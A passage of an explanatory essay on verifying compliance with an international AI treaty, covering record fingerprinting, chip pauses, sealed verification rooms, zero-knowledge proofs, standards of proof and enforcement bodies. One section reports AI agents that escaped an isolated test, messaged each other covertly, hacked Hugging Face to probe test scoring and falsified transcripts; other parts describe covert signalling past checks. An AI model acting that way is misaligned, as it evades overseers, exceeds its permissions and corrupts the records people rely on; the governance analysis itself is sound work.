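Repeating a rerun with the same wrong settings adds no evidence, no matter how many clusters take part. B would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a recording of the current that the chips drew on 14 March. The recording would be an independent check only if the update had not also changed the chips' power use.

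### Keeping the evidence

The procedure depends on A fingerprinting its records before the alarm. If A could wait until B raised a concern, it could invent a harmless job, run it, and fingerprint the false record, which would then pass every rerun. If B already holds the fingerprint from 14 March, only the original record will match it.

The same applies to the evidence for later steps. A should regularly fingerprint its maintenance logs, software versions and lists of which chips ran which jobs. If it claims in April that it replaced a faulty chip on 15 March, a log that it fingerprinted that day is much better evidence than one it prints after the accusation. (The fingerprint doesn't prove that the entry was true, only that A wrote it before it knew what it would need to explain.)

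B can use a fingerprint to detect a changed record but not to recover a deleted one, so the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* requires A to store everything the fingerprints cover for as long as the agreement specifies. One fingerprint may cover traffic from several customers. If A deletes one customer's part, nobody can recalculate the fingerprint, so B can't check the other customers' parts either. Fingerprinting each part separately would avoid this but would require storing more fingerprints.

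Storing records for a long time conflicts with privacy. Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option, and that records may contain medical data or state secrets. Among other measures, they suggest keeping records only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if the checks find no discrepancies.

Suppose A deletes its records after seven days. B raises the alarm on 17 March, and A's explanation is due on 23 March. But on 21 March A deletes the records from 14 March, so B can no longer draw the larger sample that would test the explanation. A could do this without breaking a rule, by using all the time it had to reply.

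An alarm should therefore freeze deletion automatically. The freeze has to begin before A learns which record failed, or A could delete related records first. It should cover only the relevant hall and dates. With 36 false alarms a year, as in an earlier example, about three 31-day freezes would be in force at any time, and if each covered the whole data centre, A could never delete anything. But if the recheck clears 98% of false alarms within a day, A would face a freeze of more than a day less than once a year on average.

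A freeze can't save records that A deleted before the alarm, which is a problem for tests that add up weak evidence over time. In the earlier CUSUM example, B needed an average of 29 daily checks to detect a subtle violation. If A kept records for only seven days, most of the records behind the alarm would be gone by the time it sounded. The normal storage period should therefore be comfortably longer than the slowest test usually takes.

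Baker and colleagues also suggest that B could choose fingerprints at random and ask A to keep only the matching records. If A kept records of 1% of the million jobs in the example for a year, B could still check any of 10,000 jobs, including about 50 of the 5,000 false ones. But if B chose while the jobs were still running, A might change its later work in response, so B should choose only after a batch of work is complete and A has fingerprinted all of it.

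Large customers could also keep their own records and submit them on request, according to Baker and colleagues. A would then hold less sensitive data, but after an alarm, customers as well as A would have to stop deleting records. A customer might also be helping A cheat.

Cost is a much smaller obstacle. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that the hard drives for storing a year of output from 100,000 GPUs would cost about €22.5 million. This is less than 1% of the data centre's cost, even with storage deliberately assumed to be very inefficient.

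A might still claim that a crash interrupted a job and left no complete record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a rough baseline for such crashes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Unexpected hardware failures occurred about once every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, A's 20,000 chips would have about ten a day. If A reported 30 a day, B would have reason to look more closely. The baseline counts only failures that interrupted the work, so it does not measure how often a chip silently gives a wrong answer.

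### Pausing the chips during an investigation

A secret training run could continue throughout a 31-day investigation. If the run needs 90 days and B raises the alarm on day 30, A will have finished two-thirds of it by the time B's specialists have read the code. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that, in extreme cases, B could demand that A turn off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

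A pause would assure B that no violation was continuing on the chips A had switched off, but it wouldn't stop a violation at a data centre B didn't know about. The pause would allow time for the investigation, but it wouldn't undo the progress A had already made, and A could save a copy of the unfinished model and resume training afterwards.

Turning off the chips could also destroy evidence, because they lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off. A should first copy the memory to disk and send B a fingerprint of the copy.

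The economic cost depends on how many chips stop. In a calculation about data storage, Baker and colleagues assume that renting an H100 GPU costs $2 an hour. At that price, a 30-day pause would cost about $2.9 million for a hall of 2,000 chips and $29 million for the whole data centre. If A owned five million chips and had to stop them all, it would lose $240 million a day. Customers who depended on those chips would suffer further losses. Newer chips may also cost more to rent, which would raise these estimates.

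B therefore shouldn't demand a pause after every alarm. In the base-rate example, that would cause more than 100 pauses a year, almost all of them mistaken. If B waited one day for the recheck, there would be about six pauses a year, two of them mistaken. Waiting for the larger sample would avoid nearly all the mistaken pauses, but would give A another eight days to train. On these numbers, it would be better to demand a pause after the recheck if a few days of training could be dangerous, and after the larger sample if they could not. Correlated errors would weaken the case for an early pause, because each of the ten forgotten software updates would then cause a mistaken pause.

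A partial pause might protect B almost as well at a much lower cost. Large training runs need to move far more data between chips than ordinary inference does. Scher and Thiergart describe a restriction based on this difference, in which a group of, say, 128 chips has fast connections internally but only slow connections to everything else. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but wouldn't have to see A's code. The restriction would not stop small training runs within a group, and it would become weaker if developers found ways to train while moving less data between chips.

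B might also abuse the power to pause. It could raise a concern just before one of A's companies launched a product, or keep A's chips idle while B's developers caught up. The treaty could limit this by allowing a pause only after an alarm from jointly tested instruments, and only for the chips involved. The pause could expire after seven days unless a neutral body renewed it. The treaty could also require B to compensate A if the alarm proved false, though a large bill might make B hesitate when the danger was real. Paying compensation from a shared fund would reduce that problem but also make a false accusation cheaper for B. These limits are illustrative.

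The shutdown clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues includes no time limit or compensation. It applies whenever the technical body can't get enough assurance, even if nobody suspects a particular violation, and the chips must stay off under continual checks. A could object through the draft's general dispute process, which covers any concern about how the parties carry out the agreement. But if talks between the two states failed, the dispute would go to the Executive Council, whose members could include B.

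Scher and colleagues also list remote switches that would let the council disable chips if it couldn't verify compliance. The switches could stop a violation within minutes, but anyone who gained control of them could shut down much of A's AI industry during a crisis. Local staff could instead turn the chips off while inspectors watched. That would take longer and depend on A's cooperation, but B couldn't shut the chips down from abroad.

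## What each step reveals and how to limit it

At every step of the disclosure procedure, B learns something about A's data centre besides whether A cheated. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this side effect to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. A state that is complying may therefore still refuse inspections. The problem is worst when outside observation isn't enough and inspectors have to enter places where banned and permitted work happen side by side.

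Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell banned from permitted activity and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so another country can count them by satellite without learning much more. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although Daley notes that its negotiators also disagreed about export controls and biodefence.

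### What a data centre gives away

B can see the building, power lines and cooling of A's data centre from outside, but the chips inside may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To check one training run, B might ask how many chips A has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley points out that the answers would also show how quickly A could mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites support national security.

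The next table applies this to the seven steps of the illustrative procedure.

| Step | What B might learn besides the answer | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic recheck** | How often A's machines fail | Report results in batches, after a delay |
| **Request for explanation** | A's maintenance routine and software versions | A writes the answer itself |
| **Larger sample of records** | How busy one hall was | Release only the number of matches |
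| **Fuller test output** | Which chips work together, and on what | Agree on the list of details beforehand |
| **Examination by cleared staff** | Customer data and model outputs | Let the panel answer only set questions |
| **Inspection on site** | Layout, cooling, cabling and guards | Managed access |
| **Reading of code** | How A trains and runs its models | Readers from a neutral country |

An earlier step can do more damage than a later one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. A visit therefore mainly risks exposing secrets about the site. At a military data centre, A might prefer showing B some code to allowing a visit, while a commercial developer would probably prefer the visit.

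### How false alarms use up secrecy

An honest A loses secrets only when a false alarm leads to disclosure. Its expected loss at each step is the number of false alarms expected to reach that step in a year, multiplied by how much the step reveals. Adding up the steps gives its total expected loss for the year.

In the earlier example, B's 10,000 checks produced about 100 false alarms a year, of which two remained after the recheck and 0.02 after the larger sample. Suppose A rates the damage from each disclosure in points, and any case that remains after the larger sample goes all the way to the reading of code.

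| Stage | False alarms a year | Damage from each | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic recheck** | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Explanation and larger sample** | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| **All later steps** | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |

The total is 31 points, and almost two-thirds comes from steps that an honest A would reach only once in 50 years. If forgotten software updates caused ten of the 100 false alarms, and neither the recheck nor the sample could clear those ten, about ten cases a year would reach those steps and the total would rise to about 10,000 points. On these invented figures, better maintenance logs would protect A's secrets more than any further encryption.

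The multiplication is only a rough guide. B learns less from reading the same code the tenth time than the first, so 10,000 points is probably too high. For small disclosures, the total can be too low, because B may combine several individually harmless answers to learn something damaging.

The choice of test also affects how much A reveals. In the earlier comparison of reruns, a tolerant check raised about 32 false alarms a day and an exact check raised about one a year, if hardware faults were as rare as assumed. Cankaya's exact method requires A to record more about its set-up, but only the sealed environment has to read those records. A would reveal slightly more inside that environment and far less to B.

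### Sealed rooms and fixed answers

Nuclear researchers have worked on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) lists three goals for such a test: detecting fakes, confirming genuine warheads and not collecting sensitive information. One method compares the object with a "golden copy" that inspectors have already authenticated. The radiation measurements contain so much detail that the host can't easily prove they are harmless. Designers therefore put the instrument behind an information barrier, so that it can take the full measurement while the barrier keeps the sensitive data inside.

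Both sides then have to trust the barrier's electronics. Cankaya reports that after three decades of trying, researchers have built mutually trusted electronics only as extremely simple chips. In one demonstration of sabotage, researchers altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which an inspector could hardly detect even with an electron microscope.

Cankaya's design for AI avoids the need for a shared trusted chip. In the sealed environment described earlier, a room inside A's facility, each side relies on its own computers, and no answer comes out unless they agree. The two sides jointly inspect only simple optical parts. Signals enter and leave the room as follows:

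1. B sends its choice of records through a one-way link, which A monitors for signals travelling backwards.
2. A's equipment converts the outgoing light signal to electricity and back again, and can send it on at a random time. This removes anything B's computer might have hidden in the light or the timing.
3. A fibre splitter returns a copy to B's computer, so that B can confirm that A passed on the answer unchanged.

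If the check finds no problem, the answer only needs to contain the fingerprints B asked about. Otherwise, it can identify the suspicious ones.

Any accurate check reveals something, since B must at least learn whether A passed. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) calculates the minimum disclosure for a check that distinguishes human writing from machine writing. If the check wrongly accepts 5.8% of machine-made evidence and never rejects a human, each verdict must reveal at least about 0.81 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A plain yes or no is therefore close to the least that a useful check can disclose.

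B's computer could still send a signal by making the process fail. Suppose B has secretly programmed it to give a wrong answer whenever a record mentions submarines. The computers then disagree, the process gives no answer, and B learns that the record mentions submarines. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit and proposes an agreed limit on such faults. Exceeding the limit would itself be grounds for suspicion.

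The budget would have to be small, because B's computer could also send information by choosing which checks to spoil. If it kept a secret in memory from one check to the next, ten faults among 10,000 checks could carry about 111 bits, and 12 could carry a typical 128-bit encryption key. Cankaya also proposes wiping the computer's memory after every check, which would prevent this by limiting each signal to the record being checked.

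Some AI chips already have a simpler safeguard called a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides data from the machine's owner and can certify which program ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that used such environments to run standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype protects both the model and the test questions when the developer and the auditor distrust each other. The Oxford initiative considers this kind of technology usable now for small-scale, low-sensitivity work, but expects protection for the most sensitive work to take a few years of intense effort. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial chip maker to keep out its own government or foreign ones.

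### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let A convince B that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, A could prove that a recorded output came from a model it had fingerprinted in March, and B could check the proof without seeing the model or rerunning the job. A false statement would have only a negligible chance of passing. Cankaya sees these proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed room if they become practical.

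The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an early system that took 88.3 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 15 million weights. A later system could handle a language model with 13 billion weights but was still far too slow for interactive use. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, producing a proof slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

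B could reduce the computing needed by asking for proofs of only a sample of jobs. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 times as much computing as the job itself. If A runs a million jobs a day and B samples one in 1,000, the proofs would need ten times as much computing as the whole data centre. Sampling one in a million would reduce this to 1% of the data centre's computing. But B would then check about one job a day, and its chance of finding a secret training run of 5,000 jobs would fall from 99.3% to about 0.5%.

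Researchers are also working on proofs for training. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer keeps a model's weights secret but publishes its architecture, training objective, evaluation texts and a claimed result. A might want to keep the architecture secret too. A proof about one model also doesn't rule out a second, undeclared model in the next hall, so B would still need network taps or physical sensors.

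A proof can hide the content of a job while the service around it reveals other information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what its system for commercial AI services leaves visible, including the length of a model's hidden reasoning, the timing of model updates and the timing of service outages. Customers may not mind, but a rival state could use the outages to estimate how reliable A's computing is.

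Some questions also depend on facts outside the computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants evidence that an AI-designed drug has properties only a laboratory test can confirm. It cites earlier results showing limits on short proofs for such claims, even when nobody needs privacy. A treaty banning weapons research would probably face the same difficulty, because somebody has to judge what counts as weapons research.

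### AI inspectors that give away secrets

An AI inspector could make such judgments inside the sealed room, provided B could not use it to spy on A. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that questions private material inside a trusted execution environment. A limit on the number of questions caps what a hostile auditor can extract at about 80 bits per session. One version sends the harder questions to an outside company's model, which A could hardly allow.

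At eighty bits per session, B would need 100 billion sessions to copy a model with a trillion eight-bit weights. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular hall does military work. Limiting how much information B receives therefore protects weights and code very well, but protects short strategic secrets poorly.

The answers must also have a fixed form, because free text can reveal what a model was told to hide. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write stories. A guesser then chose between two possible words and was right 79% of the time for Llama 4 and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% by chance.

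Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word did not solve the problem. Opus 4.6 avoided the subject so carefully that the omission became a clue. The guesser's success fell to 25%, so reversing its choices would have been right 75% of the time. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a more practical attack, in which a trained adversary extracted complete US Social Security numbers from AI agents. A would therefore be wise to have an inspector choose from a short list of answers, and never to let it write B a report.

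### Repeated questions and stored answers

A permitted question can become intrusive when B repeats it with different numbers. Suppose A has 20,000 chips and B may ask whether a job used more than a chosen number of them. B could start at 10,000, halve the remaining range with each question, and find the exact number used within 15 questions. *BlindStep* (2026), which describes a protocol for private computation, warns that even authorised answers may reveal broad patterns when the questions concern related data.

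A and B could prevent the halving trick by fixing the number of chips in the treaty and limiting how often B may ask. B would also learn less from random samples than from jobs it picked itself. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, so reports should come at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened.

Old answers may become more revealing as analysis improves. Daley wants limits on how long B keeps them, and records that let A confirm what B collected and disclosed. But B could not prove that it had destroyed every copy of a file it had taken home, so a deletion rule is much easier to enforce if the material never leaves the sealed room.

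Daley calls the general goal "filterability", meaning that both sides can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but gives no figures from it. He cautions that the work does not establish filterability for a whole treaty system facing a hostile state.

Finding the smallest sufficient disclosure can be hard. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (2026) studies a model in which each field of a record has a weight, and the revealed fields must rule out every bad explanation. Deciding whether a sufficient selection of fields exists within a given weight limit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A log with 40 fields allows about a trillion selections. A and B don't need the smallest sufficient one, though,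 and could agree on a reasonably small selection before the treaty starts.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that if B's analysis improves, B may detect more violations but may also learn more of A's secrets from the same data. A then restricts the data, B becomes less certain and asks for more access, and A has even more reason to worry. He explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it would.

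Suppose B needs 100 records for a 90% chance of detecting a violation, each record reveals one unit of secrets, and A will accept a loss of up to 150 units. The two can agree, because A would lose 100 units. Then new software lets B reach 90% with 50 records but extracts four units from each. A would now lose 200 units, so it refuses. If the software extracted two units from each record instead, A would still lose 100. Better analysis therefore narrows the room for agreement only if it increases what each record reveals by a larger factor than it reduces the number of records B needs.

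The calculation assumes that B receives the records. In a sealed room, new software can detect more violations while B still gets only a yes or a no. Daley's argument is much stronger for site visits and written explanations, because B can store what it learns and analyse it again years later. It also applies, though less strongly, to the yes-or-no answers, because B can combine them with satellite images, hiring data and A's power consumption.

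The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism, because governments needed fewer inspections to identify underground tests as seismology improved. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that with enough preparation, AI verification need be no harder than problems governments have already managed. That preparation would have to include privacy-preserving ways to check hardware, though. Seismometers also worked from a distance, whereas no distant sensor can yet show what a particular chip is computing.

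### Alarms raised to gain access

B might also raise an alarm just to see A's data centre. The sealed room makes this harder because both sides' computers must find the mismatch, so B can't invent one. But B could still request an inspection based on secret intelligence that A can't check.

A yearly quota on inspections would limit the damage. In the earlier example with ten forgotten software updates, about 14 cases a year remained unresolved after the larger sample, four of them real violations. A quota of 20 inspections would cover them all, but a quota of five would leave most unresolved. A could also provoke false alarms early in the year, then cheat once B had used up its inspections. To discourage this, the treaty could exempt inspections caused by A's bad records from the quota.

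Joint approval would stop more requests made on a pretext, but it would also let A block an inspection when A was guilty. A neutral body could decide instead, provided that members friendly to A could not stop a request by abstaining.

Charging B for unfounded requests is attractive because an honest B should have to pay less often than a dishonest one. Suppose exposing a real violation is worth V to B and an unfounded request costs it F. If the chance that an alarm is real is q, an honest B gains from making a request only when:

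q × V > (1 − q) × F

In the earlier example, only 4.3% of first alarms were real, so a charge above 4.5% of V would deter B from asking for access. After the automatic recheck, 68% of the remaining alarms were real, so B would still ask at any charge up to about 2.1V.

A dishonest B that knows A is innocent compares the charge with the value of the secrets it hopes to collect. The charge can therefore deter spying without deterring honest requests only if those secrets are worth less to B than 2.1V after the recheck, or 4.5% of V before it. The less each step reveals, the easier it is to find a charge that works.

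The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties allow charges only for abusive or frivolous requests, so an honest mistake need not cost the accuser anything. But somebody has to judge the accuser's motives, and a government that expects a hostile judgment may not make a request at all. An AI treaty could reduce that fear by treating any request based on a jointly tested alarm as made in good faith. The charge would then apply mainly to requests based on secret intelligence. B already has reason to avoid those requests because they might expose its sources.

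## From evidence to a finding, and from a finding to consequences

When the disclosure procedure ends, someone has to decide whether the evidence shows a violation. In the earlier example, six of the jobs B checked gave outputs that neither version of A's software could reproduce, and all six ran on the same group of 64 chips. A blames a hardware fault, but B suspects the chips were training a model.

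### Telling a fault from a violation

Investigators can start by rerunning the job to see whether the mismatch recurs. If it disappears, it probably came from the checking equipment. If it recurs, the record is wrong, but the cause could be a forgery, a faulty chip or a setting that A's staff forgot to log.

The timing and location of the mismatches also help identify their cause. Mismatches from an unlogged software update should begin at the same moment on every machine that received it. Those from a bad chip should affect many kinds of jobs over a long period. Those from a secret training run should start and stop together on chips with fast connections between them. Investigators can compare these patterns with the maintenance logs that A fingerprinted before the alarm.

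Finally, they can ask whether the error would have helped A. A random fault is about as likely to overstate A's declared work as to understate it. If the wrong records consistently overstate it, the difference could leave room for hidden computing. This is a weak clue, because a careful violator could add some harmless errors.

Investigators can combine the clues with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

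odds of a violation after a clue = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how often violations produce the clue divided by how often innocent faults do. The rates in the next table are invented, and its starting odds come from the earlier base-rate example, in which B had 4.5 real alarms for every 100 false ones.

| Clue | Violations that show it | Innocent faults that show it | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a violation |
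|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First alarm** | | | | 0.045 to 1 |
| **The mismatch recurs** | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 2.1 to 1 |
| **No known fault fits** | 80% | 20% | 4 | 8.6 to 1 |
| **All the jobs ran on one group of chips** | 60% | 60% | 1 | 8.6 to 1 |
| **The errors leave room for hidden work** | 90% | 45% | 2 | 17 to 1 |

Odds of 17 to 1 mean a 94% chance of a violation. The suspicious-looking cluster of chips doesn't change these odds, because a hardware fault would produce it as often as a violation would.

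Now suppose inspectors test the 64 chips and find one that gives wrong answers. If they would find such a chip in half of innocent cases but only 1% of violations, the chance of a violation drops to 25%. But A might have planted a worn-out chip before they arrived. If that possibility raised the 1% to 10%, the chance of a violation would still be 77%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent. The ten forgotten software updates in the earlier example break that assumption, because their mismatches recur every time and, with the log entry missing, fit no known fault. Accounting for these updates lowers the final figure in the table from 94% to about 40%.

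A and B could estimate the rates in a joint trial, using planted violations for one column and innocent faults for the other. They would still disagree about the starting odds. If A thought a violation was 100 times less likely than B did before seeing the clues, A would put the chance of a violation at only 15% after seeing them. A neutral body could avoid that argument by reporting only the combined likelihood ratio (380 here), as some forensic scientists do with DNA evidence. But a formal finding must be yes or no, so the treaty would have to set a standard of proof.

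### How much proof is enough?

The right standard depends on what follows from the finding. By the same reasoning that sets an alarm threshold from the cost of each error, B should impose a consequence only if the odds of a violation exceed this ratio:

harm from imposing it on an innocent A ÷ harm from withholding it from a guilty A

| Response | Ratio of harms (invented) | Chance of a violation needed |
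|---|---|---|
| **More frequent checks** | 0.1 | 9% |
| **Temporary limits on the chips involved** | 1 | 50% |
| **Trade sanctions** | 10 | 91% |
| **Military attack on the data centre** | 1,000 | 99.9% |

On these figures, a 94% chance would justify sanctions but not an attack.

A government that feared human extinction would use very different figures. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to prevent that outcome, and it lets a state use force as a last resort on "credible evidence", which they don't define. If a government believed that ignoring a real violation would be 100 times as harmful as a mistaken attack, the formula's threshold for attacking would be a 1% chance that the violation was real. The first alarm in the table, with a 4.3% chance of being real, would be enough. A treaty could set a higher standard for force, but a frightened government might ignore it. Scher and colleagues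 accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

International courts describe their standards of proof in words. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that very grave charges need a high degree of certainty, and it found no adequate proof that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's help. But because Albania controlled the waters, the court let Britain rely more than usual on indirect evidence. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships. B would be in a similar position to Britain, because A controls the data centre and most of the evidence.

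### Refusals and unresolved cases

Suppose A refuses to let inspectors test the 64 chips. If guilty provers would refuse 60% of the time and honest ones 20%, the refusal triples the odds of a violation and raises its probability from 94% to 98%. B would learn much less from a refusal to show code. If 90% of guilty provers and 70% of honest ones would refuse, the odds would rise by less than a third.

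If the treaty instead makes refusal itself a breach, the penalty for refusing has to be close to the penalty for the suspected violation. If it were only a fifth of the penalty for a proven training run, a guilty A would always refuse. But a heavy penalty would also punish an honest A that refuses in order to protect military secrets, which is one more reason to let A propose a different way of answering the question.

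Some cases will stay unresolved even if A cooperates fully. Punishing A for them would be unfair, but closing the case would throw away evidence that might matter after the next alarm. The parties could keep the records, reopen the case if something new turns up, and check that hall more often for a few months. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't clearly provide for this. It lists extra monitoring among the measures the council can take after determining that a violation occurred. The draft's shutdown clause would be too drastic a response to a small doubt, but in an unresolved case the council can have its technical body collect more documents and recommend a solution.

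### Violations that no government ordered

Even when a training run has been proven, the company may have hidden it from its own government. Under general international law, a state is responsible for the actions of its officials and of people it directs or controls, but not automatically for those of a private company. The state may still be at fault if it failed to take reasonable care.

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by requiring each state to prevent prohibited training by anyone in its territory. A state that discovers such a run must report and halt it, so B could treat a failure to report as a separate breach. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. That presumption would spare B a dispute about purpose like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it wouldn't establish who ordered the run.

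The violation may also have happened without anyone ordering it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it meant to keep closed. The research organisation METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

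OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. If a foreign government had asked for an explanation on 14 July, under a treaty with a five-day deadline, OpenAI could have sincerely but wrongly denied involvement on 19 July. It can also be unclear what a company "knows". OpenAI reports that one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was.

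Agents could also mislead investigators who rely on the usual clues. The attack did not improve the agents' test scores, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't work the way the agents expected. An investigator who asked who benefited would therefore have been led away from the true cause. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. In a data centre under a treaty, an agent might falsify a record before A fingerprinted it, and A would then hand over false evidence in good faith.

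The Hugging Face case involved hacking, and there is no known case of agents secretly training a large model. But if a treaty excused violations by agents, A could blame an agent whenever B caught a violation, just as it could blame a glitch. Threatening the agent with penalties may not deter it, since its goals may not extend past the end of its task. A decides which agents to run, what they can reach and how closely to watch them, so the treaty could hold A responsible for everything that runs on its chips. It could also reduce the penalty if A had taken reasonable precautions, reported the violation quickly and kept the evidence. Without some reduction, A would have a reason to hide what its agents had done.

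The investigation is a useful model with clear limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from cases noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. But METR acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and there were so many records that they relied heavily on AI to read them.

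Some readers in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected to these terms. One argued that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill can't be independent, and called for access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results. In a dispute between states, the right to investigate would have to come from the treaty, because a guilty A has no reason to invite investigators.

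### Who investigates, who decides and who punishes

Current proposals give these jobs to different bodies. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on the United States and China. Another treaty draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of the same wording but creates an international agency. Its Article III sets up a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, propose a new inspectorate but say little about findings and penalties.

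| | Scher and colleagues | Treaty draft on the book's website | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who investigates** | The US and China separately, supported by a technical body | An international agency | A new international inspectorate |
| **What can start an inspection** | A state's request or the council's own review of information | A state's request or the council's own review of information | An unusual signal, a state's request or a routine visit |
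| **Who approves a challenge inspection** | The council, by consensus | A majority of the council | Nobody, if the trigger is automatic |
| **Who finds a violation** | The council, by consensus | A majority of the council | Not specified |
| **Who punishes** | The council, or a state acting alone | The council, or a state acting alone | Not specified |

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. Each country then makes its own assessment and can draw on its own intelligence. Neither has to trust the other's analysts or a neutral body, and this may be the only arrangement both would accept. But they could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

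Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. In their data on past treaties, the states inspected each other in 95% of inspection arrangements between two states, while almost half of the arrangements in treaties with more members used an institution. But an AI inspectorate might struggle to hire. The researchers estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

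#### Vetoes

The consensus rule gives each council member a veto. Its supporters can reasonably say that neither the United States nor China would join a treaty that let other states condemn it. A veto also protects an innocent A from a hostile majority.

However, a guilty A could veto the finding against it. B would then have to rely mainly on the draft's article on "protective actions", which allows a single state to respond with anything from cyberattacks to military strikes. The council would review B's action afterwards, but B could veto any criticism. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting, but a state has little reason to wait for a ruling that its rival can block.

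The draft on the book's website avoids this problem by letting eight of the 15 council members approve an inspection. A would need more allies on the council to block one, though abstentions would help A, as they would under the test-ban treaty. A could also cause delay by rejecting the inspectors, because *Article X* requires both the accused state and the accuser to approve them. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors to reduce this risk. If A disputed the result, it might not have to face a court, because the notes in *Article XI Dispute Resolution* base the draft's rules on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree.

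#### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger means that governments do not have to accuse a rival. It also stops B from ignoring an alarm in return for a trade concession, and makes an inspection less of an insult to A.

However, if every first alarm in the base-rate example led to an inspection, about 104 alarms a year would use up a limit of 20 inspections after ten weeks. If only alarms that survived the automatic recheck counted, there would be about six inspections a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely on data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with measurements that operators volunteer. These data are much cruder than a rerun of a declared job, and the researchers leave calibrating the triggers to future work. A could also learn where a fixed trigger lies and stay just below it.

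Their proposal covers only inspections. Automatic penalties would be much harder to defend, because they would punish an innocent A after 100 of those 104 first alarms.

#### Graduated penalties

Under *Article XII* of the draft on the book's website, a state should normally try trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before it uses force. A state can lift sanctions if the finding turns out to be wrong, but it can't undo an air strike. Like partial penalties, smaller steps are also more credible.

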